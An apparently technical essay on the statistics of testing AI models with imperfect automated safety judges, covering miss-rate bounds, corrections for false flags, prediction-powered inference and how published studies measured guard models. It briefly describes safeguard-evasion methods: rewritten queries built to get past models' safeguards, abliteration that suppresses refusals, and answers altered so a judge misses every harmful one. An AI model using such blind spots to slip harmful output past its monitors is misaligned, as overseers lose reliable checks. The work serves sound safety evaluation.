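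Because a few labels leave the sensitivity so uncertain, some methods use outside information to limit it. *Sample Size Calculations for Surveys to Substantiate Freedom of Populations* (Johnson, Christensen and colleagues, 2004) sets prior distributions for a veterinary test's sensitivity and specificity when planning a survey to show that a population is free of disease. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) constrains the sensitivity and false-flag rate of a language-model judge while estimating a model's failure rate. The constraints make the estimates less variable, especially when human labels are scarce, but add a small bias. When no failures are flagged, a constraint can largely determine the upper bound. If testers assume that s is at least 0.5, the bound is never above 0.060%, and its validity depends on whether that assumption is right.

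### The Scottish blood-donor study

Thompson, Grayson and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of neutralising antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 to determine population exposure*, applied this kind of model to 3,500 blood samples given in Scotland between March and May 2020. They estimated their antibody test's sensitivity using samples from 17 people with confirmed infections but no symptoms. The test detected 16, giving an estimate of 94% with a 95% credible interval from 79% to almost 100%. They set the threshold for a positive result above the highest value among 100 pre-pandemic samples, so none of those counted as positive.

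At the lowest level of the model, the number of positive controls detected depends on the sensitivity, and the number of false positives among the old samples depends on the specificity. Each week's count of positive donors depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the true share of donors with antibodies, by the same relation as s·p + f·(1 − p). Because the model estimates these quantities together, the uncertainty in the sensitivity carries through to the estimated share.

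At a higher level of the model, the share in each health board (a regional health authority) follows an S-shaped curve over time. Each curve has its own plateau, speed and midpoint, but the model assumes that these values come from distributions shared by all the boards. Estimates for a board with few samples therefore draw on data from the others. For Greater Glasgow and Clyde, the estimated plateau was 5.4% (interval 3.2% to 7.9%).

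All 500 samples from 17 March were negative. If this batch is analysed alone and the test is assumed to give no false positives, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.6% with perfect sensitivity. With 16 of 17 controls detected, the bound is about 0.7% under uniform priors and 1.0% by the split-error method. The full model also uses the later weeks, when positives appeared, so its estimate for March depends on the assumed curve too. AI testers could use the same structure, with types of harm in place of health boards, but they would have to justify assuming that the types resemble one another.

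### When only part of the prior is known

Few testers could honestly specify a full prior for a grader's sensitivity. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) deal with a similar difficulty for safety-critical software in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*. They ask an assessor for only two probabilities: that the software will never fail, and that its failure rate is above zero but below a stated value. They then use whichever prior consistent with those probabilities gives the least favourable result after a run of tests without failures. The results were too pessimistic to be of much use, so they propose that the assessor also rule out unreasonable priors before seeing the test results.

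The same method can be applied to a grader. Suppose the testers will say only that they are 97.5% sure its sensitivity is at least 0.735. The least favourable prior puts 97.5% of the probability on exactly 0.735 and the other 2.5% on a sensitivity of zero. The chance of a clean record is then

0.025 + 0.975 × (1 − 0.735·p)^n,

which falls to 5% at a failure rate of 0.050%. This is the split-error bound again. That bound is cautious because it allows for a 2.5% chance that the grader catches nothing at all.

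If the testers were only 95% sure that the sensitivity was at least 0.735, the first term would be 0.05. The chance of a clean record would then stay above 5% at any failure rate below 100%, however many outputs they tested, so they would have no useful 95% bound.

### The limit on confidence

Software engineers described this limit in the 1990s. Life testing means running a program on many test cases and using the number of failures to bound its failure probability. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight studied what happens when some failures go unobserved in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992) and its journal version, *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing* (1994). They found that the usual analysis overstates the confidence in the bound. Imperfect detection does not necessarily prevent life testing from reaching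 the very low bounds that critical systems need, but the confidence in such a bound cannot always be made as high as desired. Higher confidence may require very strong assumptions about how failures are detected, which they thought were unlikely to hold in practice. They concluded that life testing is probably useful only where very high confidence is unnecessary.

A simple model shows how low bounds and limited confidence can occur together. Let δ be the probability that the grader catches none of a certain type of failure, for example because its instructions never mention that type. Otherwise it catches each one with probability s. If all the model's failures are of this type, the chance of zero flags in n outputs is

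δ + (1 − δ)(1 − s·p)^n.

Testing more outputs shrinks the second term but not the first, so the chance of seeing no flagged outputs never falls below δ. Confidence in an upper bound on this type of failure therefore cannot exceed 1 − δ, however many unflagged outputs are collected.

Below that level of confidence, testing can still give a useful bound. With δ = 2% and s = 1, a million unflagged outputs give a 95% upper bound of 0.00035%, only slightly above the 0.0003% that would apply if the sensitivity were certain. With the same δ, there is no 99% upper bound below 100%, even after a billion unflagged outputs. For 10,000 unflagged outputs, the 95% upper bound is 0.032% when δ is 1%, 0.046% when it is 4% and 0.069% when it is 4.9%, but there is no bound below 100% when δ reaches 5%.

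A long clean record can raise the probability that a grader is blind. Suppose testers think there is a 2% chance that their grader is blind to a certain type of failure. Given their beliefs about the model, they think a working grader would have only a 10% chance of flagging nothing. After a clean test, the probability that the grader is blind rises from 2% to about 17%, because a blind grader was certain to flag nothing. In a related point about software, Zhao and colleagues say that when testing is extremely long, doubts about whether the tests are representative and whether results are judged correctly may come to dominate.

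### Reducing the doubt about the grader

The limit applies only to evidence from the clean record. Testers can also reduce δ quickly by collecting evidence about the grader. If the grader correctly flags even one known failure of the relevant type, it is not completely blind to that type.

One flag may be luck, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the grader flags only 5% of failures of a given type, and an 80% chance that it flags 70%. If it flags one known failure of that type, the chance that its sensitivity is only 5% falls to about 1.8%. If it also flags a second, independent one, the chance falls to about 0.13%.

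This reply works only for types of failure that the testers have thought to include. Thirty calibration failures that all involve weapons instructions give little evidence about whether the grader recognises, say, encouragement of self-harm. If a model's failures might all be of one type, the attainable confidence depends on the type with the highest δ, which may be one nobody has written down. Ammann and colleagues' pessimism therefore still applies to unforeseen failures. Testers can reduce δ for the types they can list by showing the grader examples of each.

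## Correcting a count that is not zero

Suppose the test of 10,000 outputs ends with 40 flags instead of none. Some or all of the 40 may be harmless, so the testers can no longer set the false-flag rate to zero and have to correct for false flags as well as misses.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, in a paper on disease screening, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It starts from the expected flag rate, f + (s − f)·p. Setting this equal to the observed rate, k flags in n outputs, and solving for p gives

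p = (k/n − f)/(s − f).

The numerator removes the flags that harmless outputs would produce. The denominator is needed because a one-percentage-point rise in the true failure rate raises the flag rate by only s − f points.

With 40 flags in 10,000, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-flag rate of 0.2%, the estimated failure rate is (0.4% − 0.2%)/(0.8 − 0.002), or 0.25%. That is 25 failures, of which the grader flagged 20 and missed 5. The other 20 flags are false.

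If the false-flag rate f is 0.5%, the same 40 flags give an estimated failure rate of −0.13%, which is impossible. We would expect 50 false flags from the harmless outputs alone. The difference could be due to chance, since a model with no failures would receive 40 flags or fewer about 9% of the time. Or, as with zero flags, f may be lower on these outputs than on those used to measure it. Software often rounds a negative estimate up to zero, and a reader who sees only "0%" cannot tell that this happened.

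The estimate for 40 flags depends far more on f than on s:

| | f = 0.1% | f = 0.2% | f = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.7 | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| s = 0.8 | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| s = 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.22% | 0.11% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-flag rate f changes the middle estimate by half, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity changes it by less than 15%. Measuring f to within a tenth of a point takes many expert labels. If a grader flags 2 of 1,000 outputs that experts have labelled harmless, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, and across that interval the estimate of the true failure rate p falls from 0.47% to below zero.

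### Why false flags are easier to remove than misses

Testers do not have to estimate the number of false flags, because they can read all 40 flagged outputs. If reviewers confirm 20 as failures, f drops out of the formula and the estimate is

20/(10,000 × 0.8) = 0.25%.

If the sensitivity is known exactly, the 95% interval is 0.15% to 0.39%. If it is estimated from 30 known failures, of which the grader caught 24, the split-error method used for zero flags gives an upper bound of 0.50%.

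Reviewers have no such list for missed failures. The five misses are somewhere among the 9,960 unflagged outputs, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. To find them all, reviewers would have to read about 250 times as many outputs as they read to remove the false flags.

The difference arises because failures are rare. If half of the 10,000 outputs were failures, the same grader would miss 1,000 of them and leave 5,990 outputs unflagged, so a sample of 60 unflagged outputs would contain about 10 misses. With 25 failures in 10,000, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none. Statisticians have sampling designs for this case (the general approach is called double sampling), but they take much more work than reading 40 flags.

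The flag count also puts an upper limit on the false-flag rate f, even if nobody reviews the flags. If a grader is at least as likely to flag a failure as a harmless output, the overall flag rate cannot be lower than f. Hledík, Polechová and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, applied this to Slovakia's mass testing in the autumn of 2020, which covered about 3.6 million people in 79 counties. In the county with the lowest rate, 100 of 34,307 tests were positive, or 0.29%. Assuming that all 100 were false, and allowing for having picked the lowest of 79 counties, they found that the false-positive rate was at most 0.40%. This is a much tighter limit than the manufacturer's 95% interval of 0.01% to 1.78%.

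By the same argument, 40 flags in 10,000 outputs put the false-flag rate on those outputs at no more than 0.52%, with 95% confidence. A developer with a large set of mostly harmless outputs could therefore get a tight limit on f without human labels. The developer would learn nothing about misses. Hledík and colleagues write that the mass-testing data likewise gave no estimate of the test's sensitivity.

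### Intervals that include calibration error

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), corrects the scores of language-model judges with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It reports the corrected score with the Lang–Reiczigel interval, which allows for errors in the estimated s and f.

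Lee and colleagues count a *correct* response as positive, so a reader who takes numbers from their paper has to swap the labels. Their "sensitivity", q₁, is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, which is 1 − f here. Their "specificity", q₀, is the share of bad responses that the judge rejects, which is s here. The miss rate is therefore 1 − q₀, and copying the paper's sensitivity into a bound on the failure rate would use the wrong error.

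In the notation used here, with m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled harmless outputs, the variance of the estimate is

[ (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)².

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainties from the count, the sensitivity and the false-flag rate, in that order. The second term is multiplied by p², so it is close to zero when p is small. In the example with a failure rate of 0.25%, 30 labelled failures and 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the false-flag rate accounts for 82% of the variance, the count for 16% and the sensitivity for about 1%. The standard error is 0.19 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the estimate.

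Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of labels to get the shortest interval. For this example, their formula gives about one known failure for every 25 harmless outputs. This split makes sense if the testers plan to subtract an estimated number of false flags. If reviewers read the flags instead, the third term disappears and it is better to use the labels on failures.

To check the corrected interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rejects 70% of bad responses and accepts 90% of good ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, and they ran 10,000 tests at each of 21 accuracy levels. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every level. Except at a few levels, an interval based on the raw score almost never did. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers from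 Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the win rate calculated from human votes in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data.

If a judge flags 40 of 10,000 outputs, and in calibration it caught 24 of 30 known failures and flagged 2 of 1,000 harmless outputs, their formula gives an interval of 0 to 0.62% for the true failure rate. If the judge had flagged 5 of the 1,000 harmless outputs, the interval would be 0 to 0.39%. Both intervals are reasonable given the calibration data, but both include zero. A reviewer could rule out zero by reading the 40 flagged outputs and confirming at least one failure.

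They also ask when a judge is worth using at all, given that the same people could label a random sample of outputs directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses, with accuracy q, the corrected estimate has a lower variance than human labels alone only if

p(1 − p) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

This requires an accuracy of about 96% at a failure rate of 5%, about 99% at 1%, and about 99.9% at 0.1%. The judge's error rate has to be roughly below the failure rate it is measuring. The requirement is much weaker once reviewers have removed the false flags (f = 0). The same variance calculation then requires only a sensitivity above about 50%, provided the labels include enough failures to measure sensitivity.

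The Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger average error than the raw rate, according to epidemiological work from 2003 cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). This happens in the running example. The raw rate of 0.4% is 0.15 percentage points too high, and its typical error, including chance, is 0.16 points. The corrected estimate is right on average, but with 1,000 harmless labels its typical error is 0.19 points.

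Fiedler mainly warns against calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the result for another. He shows that any mismatch in the judge's error rates between the two models enters the comparison divided by s − f, known as Youden's J. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

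A safety judge may well have a J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) near 0.8, so dividing by J matters less, but a small difference in the false-positive rate f between models can still distort a comparison. Suppose two models each produce 10,000 outputs and both fail in 0.25% of them. The judge wrongly flags 0.2% of the first model's safe outputs and 0.4% of the second's, because the second writes longer refusals. The second model gets 60 flags and the first gets 40. A correction that uses f = 0.2% for both then estimates the second model's failure rate at 0.50%, twice the first's. Reading the 100 flagged outputs would show that the two models had about the same number of real failures.

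### Prediction-powered inference

The other ICML paper, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compares Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference (PPI). This method never estimates s or f. People label a random sample of m outputs that the judge has also graded, and the testers subtract the judge's average error in that sample from its overall flag rate:

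estimate = k/n − (false flags in the sample − misses in the sample)/m.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's flags. A weight, λ, determines how much the flags count and is set to minimise the estimate's variance.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Each of their simulations used 2,000 outputs, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. For the weakest judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

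They also used real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as calibration labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. However, the judges were poor, with s − f as low as 0.14, and each comparison had fewer than 50 labels.

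Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI requires the labelled sample to resemble the test in every respect that affects the judge's average error, including how common failures are. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's error rates fixed and changed only the share of good responses in the labelled sample. This biased PPI but not Rogan–Gladen.

The effect can be extreme in safety testing because testers often build calibration sets with many failures. Suppose half of the calibration outputs are failures, and the judge misses 20% of them and flags 0.2% of the harmless outputs. The judge's average error in that set is about −10 percentage points, so PPI would turn a flag rate of 0.4% into an estimated failure rate of 10.3%, when the true rate is 0.25%. Testers can avoid this by labelling a random sample, but such a sample contains hardly any failures when failures are rare.

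### Human labels that contain no failures

If the true failure rate is 0.25%, a random sample of 500 outputs contains no failures 29% of the time, and at 0.1% it contains none 61% of the time. We can still use such a sample to estimate how often the judge flags harmless outputs, and it directly gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate by the rule of three. We cannot use it to correct for misses, because it contains no failures from which to estimate how often the judge misses them.

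The methods respond to this differently:

- Rogan–Gladen needs a sensitivity, and with no failures in the sample it would have to divide zero by zero. The imaginary observations in Lee and colleagues' interval would set it to 50%, whatever the judge.
- PPI can only lower the flag rate or leave it alone. If the judge also made no false flags in the sample, PPI leaves the rate at 0.4%, and its 95% interval is 0.28% to 0.52%. This treats all 40 flags as real and excludes the true rate.
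- PPI++ sets λ to zero, because a sample without failures shows no relationship between flags and failures. Its estimate is then exactly zero, with a standard error of zero, even though the judge raised 40 flags.

The last result is dangerous if testers use PPI++ to certify a model. Under Feng and colleagues' formulas for PPI-based tests, a model would meet any target failure rate above zero whenever the human-labelled sample contained no failures. With 500 labels and a target of 0.1%, a model with a failure rate of 0.25% would pass at least 29% of the time, though the test is meant to limit such false passes to 5%. Testers could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of failures in the human-labelled sample.

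The following table compares the methods for the running example, with 10,000 judged outputs, a true failure rate of 0.25%, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2%. The first four rows use 500 further outputs, chosen at random and labelled by people. The figures come from large-sample formulas, which are optimistic here because the 500 outputs would contain only one or two failures.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
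|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.22 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.29 |
| PPI | 0.23 |
| PPI++ | 0.18 |
| Reading the 40 flags, with s from 30 known failures | 0.06 |

Reading the flags needs 70 labels instead of 500 and is about three times as precise as the best alternative. But if the 30 known failures are easier to recognise than the failures in the test, the estimate is too low, and its small standard error doesn't reflect this bias.

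None of the published experiments tests failure rates as low as one in a thousand outputs. The lowest non-zero rate in Lee and colleagues' simulations is 5%. Chen and colleagues simulate rates from 10% to 90%, and their real data are win rates between 45% and 52%. Feng and colleagues' synthetic test has a target of 25%. These papers support the corrections for benchmark scores and win rates, where both outcomes are common, but provide little evidence about rare failures. For those, Feng and colleagues suggest replacing their normal approximation with Clopper–Pearson bounds.

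### Certifying a low failure rate

The test that Feng and colleagues propose compares the judge's flag rate with L = f + (s − f)·T, the rate expected from a model exactly at the target T, less a margin for uncertainty. For a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the threshold is

L − 1.645·√( L(1 − L)/n + T²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − T)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ).

The model passes if its flag rate is below the threshold. Feng and colleagues tried this test on two collections of offensive comments and on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to safety prompts, with Llama models as judges. The test kept the risk of passing a bad model at about 5%. With good judges, it passed more of the acceptable models than a test that used only the human labels. PPI-based tests usually did even better.

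At a target of 0.1%, the same formula gives an unusable test. With s = 0.8, f = 1%, 10,000 judged outputs and 1,000 harmless calibration outputs, L is 1.08%, the margin is 0.54 points, and the threshold is 0.53%, or 53 flags. A flawless model would receive about 100 flags, all false, and would fail the test. With only 100 harmless calibration outputs, the threshold would be below zero and no model could pass.

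The target failure rate is too close to zero for this judge to measure reliably. A model that fails in 0.1% of outputs has a flag rate only 0.08 percentage points higher than a flawless one, while the standard error of the measured flag rate from 1,000 outputs is about 0.31 points. For a flawless model to have even a 50% chance of passing, the testers would need about 90,000 judged outputs and another 90,000 labelled harmless ones.

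Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good model. For a target failure rate of 0.1% and a model that fails half as often, a judge that catches 95% of failures meets this condition only if its false-flag rate is below about 0.036%. Few judges are likely to have a rate that low on answers to deliberately provocative prompts.

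The test becomes practical once reviewers read the flagged outputs. With f = 0 and 30 known failures, the threshold for 10,000 outputs is 0.032%, so the model passes with up to three confirmed failures. A model exactly at the target would average eight confirmed failures and pass about 4% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 0.02% would pass about 92% of the time, and one that never fails would always pass.

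### False flags over repeated attempts

An attacker can ask the same question many times, so some safety tests sample many answers to each prompt and count the prompt as broken if the judge flags any of them. For a model that never fails, the chance of at least one false flag in k independent answers is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Answers per prompt | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
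| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

With a false-flag rate of 1% and 100 answers to each of 500 prompts, a flawless model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to about 317 prompts if false flags were independent. The real number would probably be lower because false flags tend to cluster. A judge that reacts to a prompt's topic may flag many harmless answers to that prompt and none to others. In the extreme case, where the judge flags either every answer to a prompt or none, the share of prompts with a false flag stays at 1% however many answers the testers sample.

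The Rogan–Gladen correction works badly on the prompt-level figure. If a harmless prompt has a 63% chance of a flag, the s − f in the denominator is at most 0.37, and the variance of the estimate is more than seven times what it would be with no false flags and perfect detection. Reviewers can still read the flagged answers, because the 50,000 answers would produce about 500 false flags, and they can stop reading a prompt's flagged answers once they confirm one failure.

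Misses matter less in this kind of test, as long as they are independent. If 5 of 100 answers to a prompt are failures and the judge catches each with probability 0.8, it misses all five only 0.03% of the time. But if the judge cannot detect that kind of harm, it will miss all five, and sampling more answers will not help.

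## Measuring how many failures a grader misses

Every bound and correction so far depends on the grader's sensitivity, which testers can measure only on outputs they already know to be failures. The sample size for that measurement is therefore the number of known failures, and a well-behaved model produces few.

### The cost of natural failures

Suppose testers want to find 30 failures, and one in 1,000 of the model's outputs is a failure. Expert reviewers would have to read about 30,000 outputs carefully, on average, to find them, or about 40,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least 30. At a minute per output, reading 30,000 takes 500 hours. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, they would have to read about 3 million, which takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

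If experts read 30,000 outputs and found 30 failures, they could put the failure rate between 0.067% and 0.143% without using the grader. Measuring the grader's sensitivity this way is therefore worthwhile only if testers reuse the result in later tests, and it may not hold there if later models fail in other ways.

Even risky prompts produce few natural failures. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, put 538 plainly worded risky queries in Chinese to four large language models. Only 39 of the 2,152 answers were unsafe, five of them from the safest model. They also rewrote the queries in 21 ways meant to get past a model's safeguards, which gave 8,877 more queries per model and 7,040 more unsafe answers. They measured automated judges mainly on these provoked failures.

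Reading only the flagged outputs takes much less work but cannot reveal misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used an automated judge, StrongREJECT, to score a large number of answers to adversarial prompts, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged. Labelling the unflagged answers would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The labellers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, so most of the flags were false. But the set excluded any harmful answer that StrongREJECT missed, so StrongREJECT's miss rate remains unknown. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced part of the set, and their miss rates also apply only to failures that StrongREJECT had caught.

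### Benchmark sets of harmful responses

Testers can instead take failures from a public set of model answers that people have already labelled. This assumes that those failures are about as hard for the grader to recognise as the failures in the test. It also assumes that the labels are right and that the grader's training data did not include the same examples.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured four openly available safety judges in this way. They used answers from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful answers out of models, and took the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference. From 300 answers they drew 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones. They then had a language model rewrite each answer in three styles while keeping its meaning. A human annotator labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and agreed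 with them in 99% to 100% of cases. The miss rates were:

| Judge | Original answers | Bullet points | News report | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 failures, each miss adds two percentage points to the miss rate. WildGuard missed one of the original answers, which is compatible with a true miss rate from almost zero to 11%. Its rise to six misses in the storytelling style is at most weak evidence of a real increase, but the HarmBench classifier's rise from six to eighteen is unlikely to be due to chance. A test of a model that answers in narrative form would therefore need a calibration set in that form. Some of the low miss rates may also be underestimates, since Eiras and colleagues note that three of the judges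 were released after the benchmark and that their developers may have trained them on it or on similar data. When the researchers altered the answers to deceive the judges, one of the four missed every harmful answer.

Later measurements of the same judges on other failures gave much higher miss rates. *RealGuard* (2026), which pools several benchmarks, reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of harmful responses, more than ten times the rate in the JailbreakBench sample. Llama Guard 4 missed 47%, and Roblox Guard 1.0 missed 14%. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 90% on one of the pooled benchmarks and 45% on another, so the pooled figure depends on how many examples each benchmark contributes.

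Yang and colleagues tested seven safety judges on the answers to their rewritten queries. The best, YuFeng-XGuard, missed 36% of the unsafe answers, and the worst, WildGuard, missed 77%. Qwen3Guard, which can also return a verdict between safe and unsafe, missed 40% if that verdict counted as a flag and 55% if it did not. Another 2026 benchmark, *TRACE*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, has English and Chinese prompts and about 2,250 unsafe final answers. Of the 18 guard models tested on it, YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance between misses and false flags. It missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones.

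| Grader | Failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | JailbreakBench sample (Eiras and colleagues) | 2% |
| WildGuard | Answers to rewritten Chinese queries (Yang and colleagues) | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | JailbreakBench sample (Eiras and colleagues) | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Pooled benchmarks (*RealGuard*) | 46% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | English and Chinese answers (Wu and colleagues) | 11% |
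| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Answers to rewritten Chinese queries (Yang and colleagues) | 36% |

For 10,000 unflagged outputs, the lower of WildGuard's two miss rates gives an upper bound of 0.031% on the failure rate, and the higher one gives 0.13%. WildGuard has no single true miss rate, because a grader's miss rate depends on the population of failures. The graders measured here are all openly available models, so these figures do not carry over to the private graders that developers may use in their own tests.

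Much of the difference comes from the mix of failures. YuFeng-XGuard missed at least 73% of the unsafe answers to two of the 21 types of rewritten query, and those two types produced 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe answers. It must have caught between 77% and 84% of the unsafe answers to the other 19 types, compared with 64% overall. Its measured catch rate would have been higher on a benchmark with fewer queries of the two difficult types.

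### Failures from less safe models

A developer whose own model rarely fails can measure a grader's misses on failures from a model that fails often. Wu and colleagues gave the same prompts to two ordinary models and to versions of both that had been altered to answer harmful requests, using a technique called abliteration that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse. As a result, 45% of the final answers in the benchmark were unsafe. Yang and colleagues used four unaltered models, but about two-thirds of the unsafe answers came from the two least safe models, so the measured miss rates mostly describe answers by those two.

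Borrowing assumes that a safer model's failures look like those of a willing model, which may not be true. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) used models with reduced safety training to generate many of the harmful answers in the training set for a commercial guard model, described in Astroware AI's report *HaloGuard 2.0*. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the main set, 97.8% were harmful from the first word. A model that usually refuses may fail differently, by starting to decline and then giving part of the answer, or by drifting into dangerous detail several paragraphs into a legitimate explanation.

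A grader can also score well on the willing models' answers without reading them. If nearly every answer to a harmful request is harmful, the request alone predicts the label. Lenin and colleagues tested their guard on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 answers built around its mistakes. About half of the unsafe answers started out harmless. The retrained guard made 38% fewer false flags on six benchmarks and had a higher average F1 score.

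A guard that judges the prompt would also flag refusals of openly harmful requests, so it could not return zero flags on a test made up of such requests. The danger is in tests with innocent-looking prompts, where the guard would flag nothing, not even harmful answers, despite having caught nearly all of the borrowed failures. Testers can check for this by including matched pairs in the calibration set.

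### Planted failures

Testers can also put known failures among the outputs being graded and count how many the grader flags. Laboratories do the same with positive controls, samples known to contain what the test is meant to detect. Planting failures checks the whole procedure as it runs in practice, including the grader's instructions and any later human review. It works only if the planted outputs don't stand out. Answers copied from a public benchmark, for example, may differ in length and style from the rest of the batch, and human reviewers may notice.

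A study of peer review shows how much planted errors can reveal, even outside safety testing. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts and had two language models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, write peer reviews. The manuscripts were submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference and postdate both models' training data. A language model proposed the errors, which were then checked to make sure a reviewer could detect them. The final set had 145 errors in 55 manuscripts. Some contradicted a number or conclusion elsewhere in the text, some made a statistical claim invalid, and others misdescribed a figure.

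Each model reviewed every manuscript three times under each of twelve conditions, which varied the prompt, whether the figures were included, and the supposed authors' affiliations. Pixtral-Large then served as judge and compared the reviews with the answer key. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both its location and what was wrong. With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results and figures raised this to 22.2%. Results under the ordinary prompt varied greatly by type of error:

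| Type of error | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as "significant" with p = 0.08 | 28% | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| Number contradicted elsewhere in the paper | 1% | 3% | 36% | 20% |
| Direction of a trend reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither model reliably checked any of the nine errors visible only in a figure, and including the figures lowered the overall detection rate. The affiliations made no measurable difference.

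The effect of the instruction matters most for measuring a safety grader. It nearly doubled sensitivity without any change to the models, so a measured miss rate applies only to a grader with a particular prompt. A developer who rewrites the grading instructions needs to measure the miss rate again. The table also shows that a tester who planted only invalid statistical claims would have concluded that Pixtral-Large caught most errors.

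Each error was covered by 72 reviews, giving more than 10,000 opportunities to catch one, but the effective sample is smaller because a model that overlooks a reversed trend once will probably overlook it again. Alharbi's analysis therefore groups the results by error. Likewise, showing a grader the same 30 planted failures a hundred times in a safety test still gives a sample of only 30 failures for estimating how often it misses others.

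Matching reviews to planted errors is also a grading task, and the judge can get it wrong. An author re-examined 63 of the judge's decisions, balanced between "caught" and "missed", and agreed with 58 of them (92.1%). If the judge wrongly credited a catch in all five of the others, the true detection rate under the ordinary prompt would be about 10%. If it overlooked a catch in all five, the rate would be about 26%. The range extends further above the measured rate than below it because most of the judge's decisions overall were "missed", so a small error rate among them adds many catches. Safety testers have an easier task, since they only need to check whether the grader flagged the planted output.

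The result also depends on who wrote the planted failures. People plant the kinds of failure they can think of, and checking that each one is detectable removes the most obscure ones. The check makes it clear that a miss is the grader's error, but the test doesn't show how well the grader would catch failures that nobody anticipated.

### When the reference standard is wrong

All methods except planting rely on someone to decide which outputs are failures, and human reviewers often disagree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 model answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge missed 26 harmful answers that the experts caught, mostly subtle ones. The paper divides these 26 by all 270 answers, as Lin and colleagues did, and reports a false negative rate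 of 9.6%. Its other figures imply that about 195 of the answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

Kappa alone is not enough to calculate a grader's miss rate. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one person who labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 90 of the answers were unsafe, this kappa means about 13 disagreements. The judge's miss rate would be 14% if these were all misses and zero if they were all false flags.

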